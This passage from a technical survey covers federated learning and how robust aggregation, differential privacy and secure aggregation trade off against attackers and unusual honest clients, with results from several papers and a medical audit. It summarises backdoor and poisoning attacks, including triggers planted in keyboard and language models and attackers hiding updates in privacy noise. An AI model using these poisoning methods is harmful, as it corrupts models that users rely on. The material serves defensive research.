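| Centred clipping (v = 0, τ = 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2τ/n |
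| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | −0.33 | 2C/(n − 2f) |
| Median | 1 | −1 | 2C |
| Geometric median | 1 | −1 | 2C |
| Krum | 1 | −1 | 2C |

Krum and the two medians follow the majority, and here one client decides where the majority lies. The limits in the last column come from Xiang and colleagues, except the one for the median. They give 2C√d for it, which is too pessimistic. With an odd number of clients, the median is a trimmed mean that keeps a single value, so their argument for the trimmed mean gives 2C.

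When one client's value for one parameter rises and the other clients' values stay fixed, the output doesn't change while that value is among the f lowest or f highest, because the server drops it. While the server keeps the value, the output rises by 1/(n − 2f) for each unit the value rises. The output therefore changes in every parameter by at most 1/(n − 2f) of the client's own change. The whole output changes by at most 2C/(n − 2f), however many parameters the model has.

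With 1,000 clients, 250 attackers and C = 1, this limit is 0.004, twice the 0.002 of a plain average. Krum's limit is 2 for any number of clients, so it needs 500 times as much noise as a limit of 0.004 does.

Gu and colleagues chose centred clipping for their method, DP-BREM, because it is an average of clipped terms. Each client sends its momentum, and the server clips, averages and adds noise. The privacy guarantee is item-level. Because a record affects a client's momentum for many rounds, the privacy accounting has to cover the momentum, not just the latest gradient.

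### ByzULDP, step by step

Xiang and colleagues built a user-level method, ByzULDP, around the trimmed mean. One round goes as follows:

1. Each client computes a gradient on a random batch of its data and clips it to length C.
2. The client updates its momentum with this gradient and sends the result mᵢ. An attacker sends anything.
3. The server blends each message with R̃, the noisy result it published in the previous round: Mᵢ = β · R̃ + (1 − β) · mᵢ.
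4. The server takes the trimmed mean of the blended messages.
5. It adds Gaussian noise, publishes the sum as the new R̃ and uses it to update the model.

The blending in step 3 lowers the sensitivity, the largest change one client can cause, to 2(1 − β)C/(n − 2f). R̃ is the same for every client and already public, so using it again reveals nothing new. Only the other part of Mᵢ depends on the client, and blending multiplies that part by 1 − β. With 1,000 clients, 250 attackers, C = 1, δ = 0.0001 and a total ε of 8 over 800 rounds, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.12 without blending and 0.018 with β = 0.85.

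This helps less than it seems to, because the new updates also count for only 15% of the result, so signal and noise shrink together within a round. Shifting and rescaling all the messages in the same way does not change which values the server trims, so the published result is exactly a running average of noisy trimmed means. As with client momentum, noise from different rounds partly cancels in this average, and the noise settles at about 0.035. The guarantee by Xiang and colleagues depends on the blending, because for losses that are not bowl-shaped, the privacy part of their error bound keeps growing with the number of rounds if β = 0.

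### What attackers add to the cost of privacy

Xiang and colleagues also proved how much error no algorithm with user-level privacy can avoid, even with a trusted server. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance between the trained model and the best model for the honest clients is at least of order

(f/n) · G²/μ² + (1 + f/n) · d·G²·ln(1/δ) / (μ²ε²(n − f)²),

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The first term is the cost of robustness alone. In the second, the attackers multiply the cost of privacy by 1 + f/n, which is below 1.5 because fewer than half of the clients are attackers. The n − f in the denominator is the number of honest clients. Up to constants, then, attackers hardly change what privacy costs.

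To derive the part of the bound that involves both attackers and privacy, the proof splits the clients into three groups. In every parameter, the data of one group average to a positive value, those of another to the negative of that value, and those of the third to zero. Different combinations of these groups could be the honest clients. The best models for these combinations are far apart, but no private algorithm can determine from the messages which combination is honest. The bound does not depend on the number of records per client, m, because in the worst case a client holds m copies of one record.

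ByzULDP reaches this bound for strongly convex losses, up to constants and a factor for the shape of the loss, when attackers make up a fixed share of the clients. For other losses, a gap remains between the bound and the algorithm's error. The analysis also assumes that every client takes part in every round with a single gradient step, and that no gradient is longer than C. It does not yet cover federations of phones, which select a few clients at a time and let them take many steps.

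In the experiments, 250 of 1,000 clients were attackers, and each client held images from only two of the ten classes in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The network had about 26,000 parameters. Without privacy noise, centred clipping was more accurate than the trimmed mean on MNIST under all four attacks, for example 90.0% against 85.9% when every attacker copied the same honest client. With user-level privacy, the trimmed mean was best, and centred clipping was the only other rule inside ByzULDP that reached a useful accuracy. Xiang and colleagues attribute the change in order to centred clipping's threshold τ, which people usually set by a rule of thumb and can be much larger than C.

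Turning off the blending lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Blending also helped when no noise was added. Under the copying attack on MNIST, it raised the geometric median's accuracy from 40.5% to 79.2%. This gain more likely comes from averaging over rounds. Xiang and colleagues attribute it to the shared R̃ pulling the updates together, but R̃ pulls the attackers' updates in just as much. Blending does not always help. With it, the median's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 21.6% under another attack.

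### Noise that cancels between clients

Clients that do not trust the server can still avoid most of the accuracy loss from local noise if they trust one another a little. In the 2025 paper that introduced the CAF filter, Allouah and colleagues have every pair of clients agree on a secret random seed before training. In each round, both members of a pair generate the same noise vector from their seed. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

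Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 1, 2 and 3. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 3, and B and C share 4. If A sends 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, B sends 2 − 5 + 4 = 1 and C sends 3 − 3 − 4 = −4, the messages add up to 6, just as the updates do. The server cannot recover any single update, but the shared noise cancels in the sum.

Each client also adds a little independent noise, which does not cancel and so protects the published sum. The variance of this noise can be about n times smaller than under local privacy. The seeds add little communication, since they are integers that clients exchange only once.

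Attackers can weaken the scheme by not subtracting their half of the shared noise, which leaves that noise in the sum. They can also give the server their seeds, which lets it remove the noise they share with honest clients and see those clients' updates more clearly. The honest clients are then protected only by the noise they share with one another and their own independent noise.

The paper's condition can be used to calculate how much noise remains with 100 clients, ten of them attackers. The unit here is the noise variance that each client needs under local privacy. The sum of the 90 honest updates then contains 90 units under local noise and one unit if a trusted server adds the noise. With shared noise, the sum contains about 22 units if all ten attackers reveal their seeds, assuming the shared and independent noise have equal variance, and about 10 if none does. If even one attacker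 keeps its seeds secret, honest clients can leave out the independent noise, because the noise they share with that attacker gives the same protection.

The table compares the error from user-level privacy, leaving out constants and logarithms, for these 100 clients, a million parameters and ε = 1.

| Who adds the noise | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server (ByzULDP) | (1 + f/n) · d/(ε²n²) | 110 |
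| Clients with shared seeds and CAF | (f + 1) · d/(ε²n²) | 1,100 |
| Each client alone | d/(ε²n) | 10,000 |

All three errors are too large for a useful model, but they fall at different rates as the federation grows. With 10,000 clients, a tenth of them attackers, the errors are 0.011, 10 and 100. In both cases, the error with shared seeds is a tenth of the error with local noise. In general, shared seeds reduce the error by a factor of about n/f, which does not grow with the federation if attackers remain a fixed share of clients.

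Each message is still about as noisy as under local privacy, so the server needs a rule that works well with noise in many dimensions. If it replaces CAF with the trimmed mean, the guaranteed error rises to f · d/(ε²n), which is worse than the guarantee for local noise with CAF when there are two or more attackers.

Allouah and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients whose data were alike. The attackers shifted their updates by little enough to pass as ordinary variation. With five attackers who kept their seeds, accuracy was 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers revealed their seeds, accuracy fell by eight points on MNIST and barely changed on Fashion-MNIST. The gap was wider with ten attackers. Training with local noise hardly got above 30%. The accuracy is encouraging, but the user-level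 ε was between 26 and 40. At ε = 26, the factor e^ε is about 200 billion, so the formal guarantee means almost nothing.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation takes the idea of cancelling noise further by hiding clients' updates so that the server learns only their sum. In *Armadillo* (2025), each client encrypts its update with its own key. The server adds up the encrypted updates, which gives the sum of the updates encrypted under the sum of the keys. Each client also splits its key into pieces and gives them to other clients, who add up the pieces they hold. From these totals, the server reconstructs the sum of the keys but no single key. This works even if some of the clients holding pieces drop out.

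The server cannot run a robust rule such as Krum, a median or CAF under this protocol, because these rules need each client's update and the server receives only the sum. In the earlier example with ten clients, where the attacker sends −15, the server would receive −10, which is also the sum if ten honest clients each sent −1.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the model computed from their sum can still reveal whose data went in, so differential privacy is still needed. If each of 100 clients adds a hundredth of the required noise variance, the sum carries as much noise as a trusted server would have added, and no one sees the lightly noised updates. Attackers may leave out their noise, so if ten of the clients are attackers, each honest client would have to add about 11% more variance.

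Making clients prove that their hidden updates obey a limit can recover some robustness. Centred clipping suits this well because each client can clip the difference between its momentum and the last published result, and the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. Gu and colleagues use this approach in DP-BREM+, the version of their method for an untrusted server. Clients generate the noise jointly, and the protocol verifies both their inputs and the noise. DP-BREM+ gives the same privacy and robustness guarantees as the version with a trusted server.

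The protocol's weakness is that it checks each update by itself, so an attacker can send the most harmful vector that still satisfies the limit. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRoVeFL* that several systems of this kind use the previous model update as their trusted reference and do not compare the clients' current updates with one another.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

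Secure computation can apply a full robust rule without showing anyone the updates, but the amount of work depends on the operations in the rule. Adding encrypted numbers takes little computation, while comparing or sorting them takes a lot. According to *Giskard* (2026), a rule suits large-scale secure computation if it uses mostly linear operations and avoids extensive comparisons, sorting, divisions and spectral computations (those that find eigenvalues or eigenvectors). Averaging fully meets these conditions but gives no robustness. CAF, which copes best with noisy updates, has to find an eigenvector in every pass.

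*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, gives figures for a system by Choffrut and colleagues that computes the trimmed mean entirely on encrypted updates. The system matched the accuracy of training without encryption on simple image tasks. But with nine clients and a model of 713,000 parameters, a single aggregation took more than two minutes, 110 times as long as an encrypted average of a larger model. Aggregation alone would take at least 33 hours over 1,000 rounds. Using only some of the clients in each round cut this to 39 seconds per aggregation, or about 11 hours over 1,000 rounds.

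Another approach divides the work among the clients. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each client splits its update into shares that reveal nothing on their own, and clients run a rule such as Krum on the shares. The drawback is the amount of communication. With n clients and d parameters, one step requires each client to send on the order of d·n numbers and the server on the order of d·n². For 100 clients and a million parameters, that is about 100 million numbers for each client and 10 billion for the server.

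PRoVeFL spreads the trust over several servers instead. They create a joint encryption key, and decryption requires all of them, so a single honest server is enough to protect the updates. For Krum, the method works like this:

1. The servers generate a secret random number r that none of them knows, and publish it in encrypted form.
2. Clients use it to send their updates multiplied by r and encrypted, so no server can read them.
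3. The servers compute the squared distances between the encrypted updates.
4. They jointly decrypt the distances, all of which are now multiplied by r², and find the update with the lowest Krum score. Since the multiplier is the same for all of them, the order is correct.

The computationally heavy comparisons therefore happen on decrypted numbers. A malicious client knows its own update, so it could recover r with one division if a dishonest server showed it that update multiplied by r. To prevent this, PRoVeFL adds a random amount to each value before decryption, too small to change the order. The servers still learn the order, and therefore which clients are unusual. Kasyap and colleagues report speeds up to 100 times those of Prio and ten times those of ELSA, two earlier systems that divide trust between servers. Like secure aggregation, the method protects the messages but doesn't give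 the finished model a differential privacy guarantee, so someone still has to add noise.

### Efficiency as a third requirement

Allouah and colleagues argue from costs like these, in their position paper, that robustness, user-level privacy and efficiency (computing time, communication and the amount of data needed) form a trilemma. Under worst-case assumptions about attackers, a system can have any two but not all three. They advise choosing two deliberately and stating how far the system relaxes the third.

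Only the accuracy part of this argument rests on a theorem, the cited lower bound for local noise. The part about computing time rests on how slow known methods such as SMEA and CAF are. CAF already has a faster variant, and nothing rules out a fast robust rule on hidden updates.

The trilemma is also less severe when clients accept some trust. ByzULDP needs only a trimmed mean, which takes little more computation than sorting the values of each parameter, and its error is close to the best possible. Allouah and colleagues list intermediate arrangements, such as shared seeds or a trusted shuffler, a separate party that removes the names from messages before the server sees them. With a shuffler, private training can be as accurate as with a trusted server. Their argument is most convincing when clients trust neither the server nor any other party.

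### What large deployments do

The deployments they describe are mostly designed for privacy and efficiency. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, trains its language models with federated averaging, secure aggregation and a per-client privacy budget of ε below 10, and each phone sends less than 40 kB per round. They describe its robustness as "unaddressed". Groups of 20 to 100 hospitals that train diagnostic models on X-ray or MRI images have made a similar choice, using secure aggregation and noise added by each hospital, with ε of about 1 to 3. Designers of autonomous vehicle fleets give up privacy instead, because updates have to arrive within about 100 milliseconds and a few compromised cars could endanger the rest.

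These choices leave openings for attackers. In one experiment, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, two malicious phones out of about 20,000 planted a trigger that made a keyboard model suggest words of the attackers' choice 94% of the time. In another, on medical images, poisoning a tenth of the hospitals cut a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance. Allouah and colleagues blame the privacy noise for hiding the harmful updates, but with secure aggregation the server would not have seen individual updates even without noise.

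## When clipping and noise limit attackers

Clipping and noise can also limit attackers, provided that a trusted server applies both. Clipping caps how much any one client can change the model, and noise can make a small change hard to distinguish from chance.

In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker sent −15 and moved the average from 0.56 to −1. If the server clips every update to length 1, the −15 becomes −1 and the average is 0.4. When the server clips updates to length C, one client can move the average of n updates by at most C/n in a round, compared with sending zero.

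An attacker can push in the same direction every round, though. With 1,000 clients, C = 1 and 400 rounds, these pushes move the model by 0.4 in total. Suppose the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the sum of the updates in each round. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, so over 400 rounds it typically moves the model by 20 · √400 / 1,000 = 0.4 along any given direction. Honest training could therefore easily have produced the same model by chance. Ten attackers could move it by 4, which is ten times the typical effect of the noise.

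### From one attacker to several

The definition of differential privacy makes this argument exact, whatever the attackers do. Let p be the probability of some bad outcome when all clients are honest, and let ε be a user-level guarantee that covers replacing one client with another. Replacing one honest client with an attacker raises the probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. Replacing a second multiplies that by e^ε again and adds another δ. After k replacements,

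P[bad outcome] ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy. The table shows the factor e^(kε), which matters most.

| | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| ε = 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| ε = 8 | 3,000 | 26 billion | 6 · 10³⁴ |

Suppose one in 1,000 training runs without attackers would produce the misbehavior the attackers want. With ε = 1, three attackers can raise this chance to at most about 2%. With ε = 8, the bound is useless even for a single attacker because it exceeds 100%.

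### A certificate against poisoning

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used group privacy to certify individual predictions. Let F₁ be the model's confidence in its preferred answer and F₂ its confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the randomness of training. Leaving δ aside, k attackers can at most divide F₁ by e^(kε) and multiply F₂ by e^(kε). The preferred answer therefore stays the same as long as

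k < ln(F₁/F₂) / (2ε).

With confidences of 0.95 and 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.3 for ε = 0.63, so the certificate covers two attackers. It covers one attacker for ε = 1 and none for ε = 8. The certificate holds against any attack.

Lowering ε can reduce the number of attackers the certificate covers, because the extra noise makes the model less confident and brings F₁ and F₂ closer together. Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 clients training a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The certificate covered the most attackers, about four, at ε = 0.63, and fewer at both larger and smaller values. The certificate also depends on δ. With ε = 0.63 and their δ of 0.0029, the full formula cannot cover more than four attackers even if the model is completely certain. The certificate covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

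The certificate applies to the average prediction over many training runs, which Xie and colleagues estimated by training 1,000 models. Each model uses the clients' data again, so by simple addition 1,000 models with ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630. A server that trains one model keeps ε at 0.63 but has only one sample from which to estimate the average.

They also bounded how far attackers can lower a loss of their choosing, such as the model's error on a task they have planted. With k attackers, the expected loss cannot fall below e^(−kε) times what it would be without them, apart from a term for δ. The bound still allows three attackers at ε = 1 to cut the loss to about a twentieth. It always tightens as ε falls, even when the noise makes the model less accurate.

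### Why the server has to clip and add the noise

With item-level privacy, k counts poisoned records instead of malicious clients. If one client poisons 100 records and ε is 0.5 per record, the exponent kε is 50 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The item-level certificate also holds only if attackers follow the training procedure. They may falsify their records, but must sample, clip and add noise as instructed.

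User-level privacy with a trusted server avoids both problems, because the server clips each client's update and adds the noise itself. When clients add noise locally, the honest clients' noise still reaches the average, but the server cannot enforce the clipping bound. In the earlier example with a million parameters, an attacker could have 194 times as much influence as clipping was meant to allow.

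### Clipping with a little noise

Clipping and noise might stop attacks in practice even when ε is too large for a certificate. Experimenters have mostly tested this on backdoors, in which attackers train the model to give a wrong answer to particular inputs while it works normally on others.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly lowered the model's accuracy on its main task. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, including one attacker that knew the clipping bound and kept its updates within it. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, since most honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound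 of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the attack. They called the combination of clipping and noise weak differential privacy because they chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, without a target for ε. They expected that stronger attacks within the clipping bound were possible.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared these defences with stricter privacy. The experiment had 2,400 clients, with 24 in each round, again including one attacker. The attacker trained the model to read any digit with one altered pixel as a zero.

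| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 and a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

In Naseri and colleagues' test, a well-chosen clipping bound was enough to defend against the backdoor. Clipping at 3 stopped it almost as well as central noise with ε = 3 and kept the main accuracy about twelve points higher. Their conclusion that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone or weak differential privacy holds for clipping at 5.

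Unlike weak differential privacy, the stricter methods protect privacy. In a separate test with four clients, Naseri and colleagues had an attacker guess whether particular images were in the training data. The attacker was right 75% of the time without a defence, 71% with weak differential privacy and 52% with central noise at ε = 5.8; random guessing would score 50%. Central noise lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 69%.

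Clipping and noise also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. When 50 of 100 clients were attackers, the backdoor still had an accuracy of 42% under weak differential privacy.

Stronger attacks followed, as Sun and colleagues had expected. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on language models that alters only the parameters for rare words. Clipping barely changed the final result, and the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time even with enough noise to harm the main task. The next section covers an attack on fairness that weak differential privacy also fails to stop.

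### Attackers who skip the noise

The table's results for local noise assume that the attackers add noise too. When Naseri and colleagues let them skip it, the backdoor worked better than with no privacy protection. The attackers' updates then kept their full strength, while noise weakened everyone else's.

Skipping the noise can also expose an attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, using item-level noise from each client and six defences that filter out suspicious updates. On handwritten digits with ε = 5, when six of the 30 clients in a round were attackers who skipped the noise, they succeeded almost 100% of the time if the server had no filter. Two of the filters, DeepSight and Flame, cut this to about 11%.

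Attackers who added the noise each had less effect but were harder to find. Without a filter, their success rate was 41% with two attackers, 82% with four and 97% with six. The DeepSight filter removed none of the six, and their success rate was still 96%. FreqFed held these attackers to 12%, but those who skipped the noise reached 100%. None of the six filters stopped both kinds of attacker.

Li and colleagues then designed an attack that hides in the noise without losing strength. It succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six filters, across four image and text datasets. All the countermeasures they tried reduced accuracy or privacy. Local noise is therefore not a dependable defence against backdoors, even when combined with a filter.

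### Private estimators are robust

Privacy and robustness are more closely connected in statistical estimation, where the task is to estimate a quantity such as an average from samples of a single distribution. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a private estimator that rarely fails is automatically robust. The proof uses the group-privacy argument above, with a badly wrong estimate as the bad outcome.

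Suppose an estimator with ε = 1 and δ = 0 fails on clean data once in a billion runs. It fails at most 0.002% of the time with ten corrupted inputs, and at most 49% of the time with twenty. An estimator that fails on clean data with probability β can withstand roughly ln(1/β)/ε corrupted inputs, regardless of the dataset's size.

Withstanding a fixed share of corrupted inputs therefore requires an extremely small β. For 1% of 10,000 inputs and ε = 1, β must be below e^(−100), or about 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴. Running an ordinary estimator many times to make failure less likely would weaken the privacy guarantee with each run. The value of δ must also be extremely small, because with δ = 0.00001 and ten corrupted inputs, the δ term alone allows a 13% chance of failure. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private estimators for many problems have tiny failure probabilities. According to *Robustness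 Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022), most of the ones that run in a reasonable time do not.

### Making a robust estimator private

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) describes a way to turn a robust estimator into a private one, which Hopkins and colleagues found independently. For each possible answer, the method counts how many inputs would have to change for the robust estimator to give that answer, or one close to it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · count/2).

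For example, suppose 101 people report values between 4 and 6, the estimator is the median and ε = 1. An answer that needs one change has a weight of 0.61. At least 51 people would have to change their values to make the median 50, so that answer has a weight of about 8 · 10⁻¹². The result is private because changing one input changes every count by at most 1. Each weight and the sum of the weights then change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. The result is accurate because moving a robust estimator far requires changing many inputs.

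For low-dimensional problems, Asi and colleagues proved that the smallest possible error of a private estimator matches that of a robust estimator facing 1/ε corrupted inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Requiring ε = 0.1 is thus about as hard as withstanding ten corrupted inputs. In higher dimensions, the two errors can differ by a factor that grows with the dimension.

The general method can take exponential time, but Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for estimating the mean and covariance of normally distributed data. These versions also withstand a nearly optimal share of corrupted inputs. Hopkins and colleagues describe a potential equivalence between private and robust estimation for sufficiently well-behaved problems, but give examples where the general conversion does not produce the best private estimator.

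Robustness alone does not make an estimator private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness is only meaningful for data that follow some assumed pattern. Privacy also has to hide changes to ordinary inputs, not only to outliers. In the earlier example with five clients, changing one client's value moved the median from 1 to −1, although every value was ordinary.

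All these theorems assume a trusted server. The server has to see all the inputs, for example to count how many would have to change, and only the final answer is private. According to Allouah and colleagues, privacy and robustness help each other if the server is not curious, but conflict if it is, because the clients then have to protect every message. The theorems also usually assume that honest inputs come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of data from hospitals or phones.

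### Who adds the noise, and how many attackers there are

Differential privacy can limit attackers if a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise. A cryptographic protocol can replace the trusted server if it verifies the clipping and the noise, as DP-BREM+ does. If each client adds its own noise, attackers can leave it out or use it to make their malicious updates harder to detect.

Even with a trusted server, the guarantee is useful only if kε, the number of attackers times ε, is at most about 1 to 3. Adding clients does not help if attackers remain a fixed share of them. With ten times as many clients, the server can add ten times as much noise to the sum without making the average noisier, so ε falls to about a tenth. But there are also ten times as many attackers, so kε stays about the same.

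If 0.1% of a million phones are attackers, keeping kε at 1 requires ε = 0.001. The bound of ε = 10 for Google's keyboard models lets a single phone change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 22,000, which is too much to certify any robustness. A trusted server can withstand a fixed share of attackers by running a robust aggregation rule before it adds the noise, as in ByzULDP.

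## What robust aggregation does to unusual honest clients

Robust aggregation rules discount honest clients with rare data along with attackers, because both send updates that lie far from the rest. The defence can therefore remove the influence of the clients that fairness methods are meant to protect, even when nobody attacks.

### Trimming the ten clients

In the earlier example, seven of ten clients send +1 and two with unusual but genuine data send −1. Suppose the tenth client, the attacker, sends −10. The table shows what each rule returns, and what it would return if the tenth client were honest and sent +1.

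| Rule | Attacker sends −10 | Nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 0.67 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped at each end | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Centred clipping (v = 0, τ = 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Dropping one value at each end removes the attacker's −10 and keeps both unusual clients. If the server drops three at each end, it removes the attacker, both unusual clients and three common clients. Four values of +1 remain, so the result is the same as if the unusual clients had not taken part. In a real model, a client loses its influence only on the parameters where its values are extreme.

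When nobody attacks, a server that trims to exclude an attacker excludes an unusual honest client instead. Even the mildest trimming moves the result from 0.6 to 0.75. Centred clipping drops no clients, so the unusual ones keep their influence here.

An attacker can exploit this by sending +1. The server then receives the same numbers that produced the right-hand column, although the honest average is still 0.56. The median returns 1, a much worse estimate than the plain average of 0.6. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) calls this a mimic attack. The attackers all copy one honest client, and the server cannot filter them out because their updates are identical to a genuine one.

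### The cost of assuming too many attackers

The server decides how many values to drop by guessing the number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed the effect of a wrong guess. If the guess is too low, the error has no limit. For example, if two of the ten clients send −1,000 and the server drops one value at each end, one −1,000 remains and the average is about −125.

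If the guess f̂ is at least the true number f, the error is bounded, but it grows with f̂. Recall that a rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance among the honest updates. Chen and colleagues proved that no rule built for f̂ attackers can have a κ below

f̂/(n − f − f̂),

and that a combination of known rules comes within a constant factor of this. With ten clients and one real attacker, the expression is 0.125 if the server assumes one attacker, 0.5 if it assumes three and 0.8 if it assumes four. The extra error matters only if honest clients differ, since κ multiplies their variance.

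A cautious designer will therefore overestimate the number of attackers, which reduces the influence of unusual honest clients. Sampling clients pushes the estimate higher still, because some rounds will by chance include more attackers than average. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for a safe estimate. Suppose 10% of a large population are attackers and the server samples 50 clients in each of 1,000 rounds. The average round will include five attackers, but the server must plan for 18 to be 99% sure that no round has more. A trimmed mean then drops the 18 highest and 18 lowest values for each parameter and averages the remaining 14. An honest group as large as a third of the sample can lose all influence on a parameter. With 500 clients per round, the server has to plan for 86 attackers, which is 17% of the sample instead of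 36%, so larger samples make it less likely that minorities are excluded.

### Three medical federations

Malkani's November 2026 audit measured these effects on real divisions of medical data, covering heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer survival data from six regions and images of skin lesions from six centres. It compared eight rules: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several of Krum's best-scoring updates), Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming), the geometric median and centred clipping. Each rule had one version that weighted clients equally and another that weighted them by number of records. The audit took 54,214 training runs, with 20 random seeds for most settings.

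Bulyan needs at least seven clients to withstand one attacker, so it was invalid in every setting. Krum and Multi-Krum were invalid for the four heart hospitals. With those four clients, the trimmed mean is identical to the median.

The next table shows results with equal weights when the server defends against one attacker but nobody attacks. Each cell gives the average score, followed by the worst-served hospital's score. For heart disease, the score is accuracy. For breast cancer, it is the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk. For skin, it is accuracy averaged over lesion types.

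| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 / 63.8 | 48.0 / 36.8 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
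| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |

Krum did worst because it uses a single hospital's update in each round. On the breast cancer data, it selected Canada, the smallest region, with 40 training patients, 4.4 times as often as if it had selected every region equally. Centred clipping scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and 2.5 points above it on the third. However, Malkani tuned its clipping length separately for each dataset, and the models were all small and linear. The skin lesion model used features from a network trained elsewhere.

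Malkani measured each hospital's influence under robust aggregation by dividing its actual share of the combined update by its nominal share, so a value of 1 means full influence. With equal weights, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all gave less influence to hospitals whose updates were further from the rest. For heart disease, the most distant updates came from the smallest hospital, the Swiss one with 30 training patients, and its influence fell to between 0.49 and 0.66. For skin lesions, the most distant updates came from larger centres. The largest, with 9,930 images, had an influence of 0.48 under the median and 0.43 under the geometric median, while the smallest had about 1.6.

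A designer cannot tell from a hospital's size whether a robust rule will reduce its influence. A hospital that loses influence is not always served badly. On the heart data, the median halved the Swiss hospital's influence but raised the worst hospital's accuracy from 66.6% to 69.8%. On the skin data, the geometric median raised the smallest centre's accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3%, but the worst-served centre's accuracy fell by six points. The heart result is uncertain because it rests on four hospitals and small test sets.

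### When one hospital holds most of the data

Weighting hospitals by their number of records raised the accuracy of plain averaging on all three datasets, by 5.2 points on the skin data. With a median, however, this weighting can let a single hospital determine the model. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights from the lowest value until it reaches half of the total. One skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so the sum reaches half at that centre's value wherever it falls in the order, and the weighted median is always that value. The same happens with the weighted geometric median.

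Without an attack, the weighted median gave this centre almost all the influence. The worst centre's accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 48.8% under weighted averaging, and another centre's fell from 74.3% to 43.1%. Malkani also trained models with one centre left out. Under the weighted median, the five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving, so they gained practically nothing from taking part. When the dominant centre turned malicious, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing.

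Weighted centred clipping matched weighted averaging when nobody attacked (54.6% against 54.8%, with the same 48.8% for the worst centre). But it also failed when the dominant centre attacked, because that centre outweighed all the honest ones combined. Malkani advises that the server count hospitals equally when it chooses which updates or values to keep, and apply the weights only when it averages what is left. Under attack, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum performed far better in this form than the weighted median did.

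However, equal weights do not protect the worst-served hospital from subtle attacks. In one test on the heart data, the attacker sent an update one standard deviation from the honest average in every parameter. The worst-served honest hospital's accuracy fell by 0.3 points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points under the median. The median did worse because a small shift in one hospital's values can change which value is in the middle.

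### An attack on fairness itself

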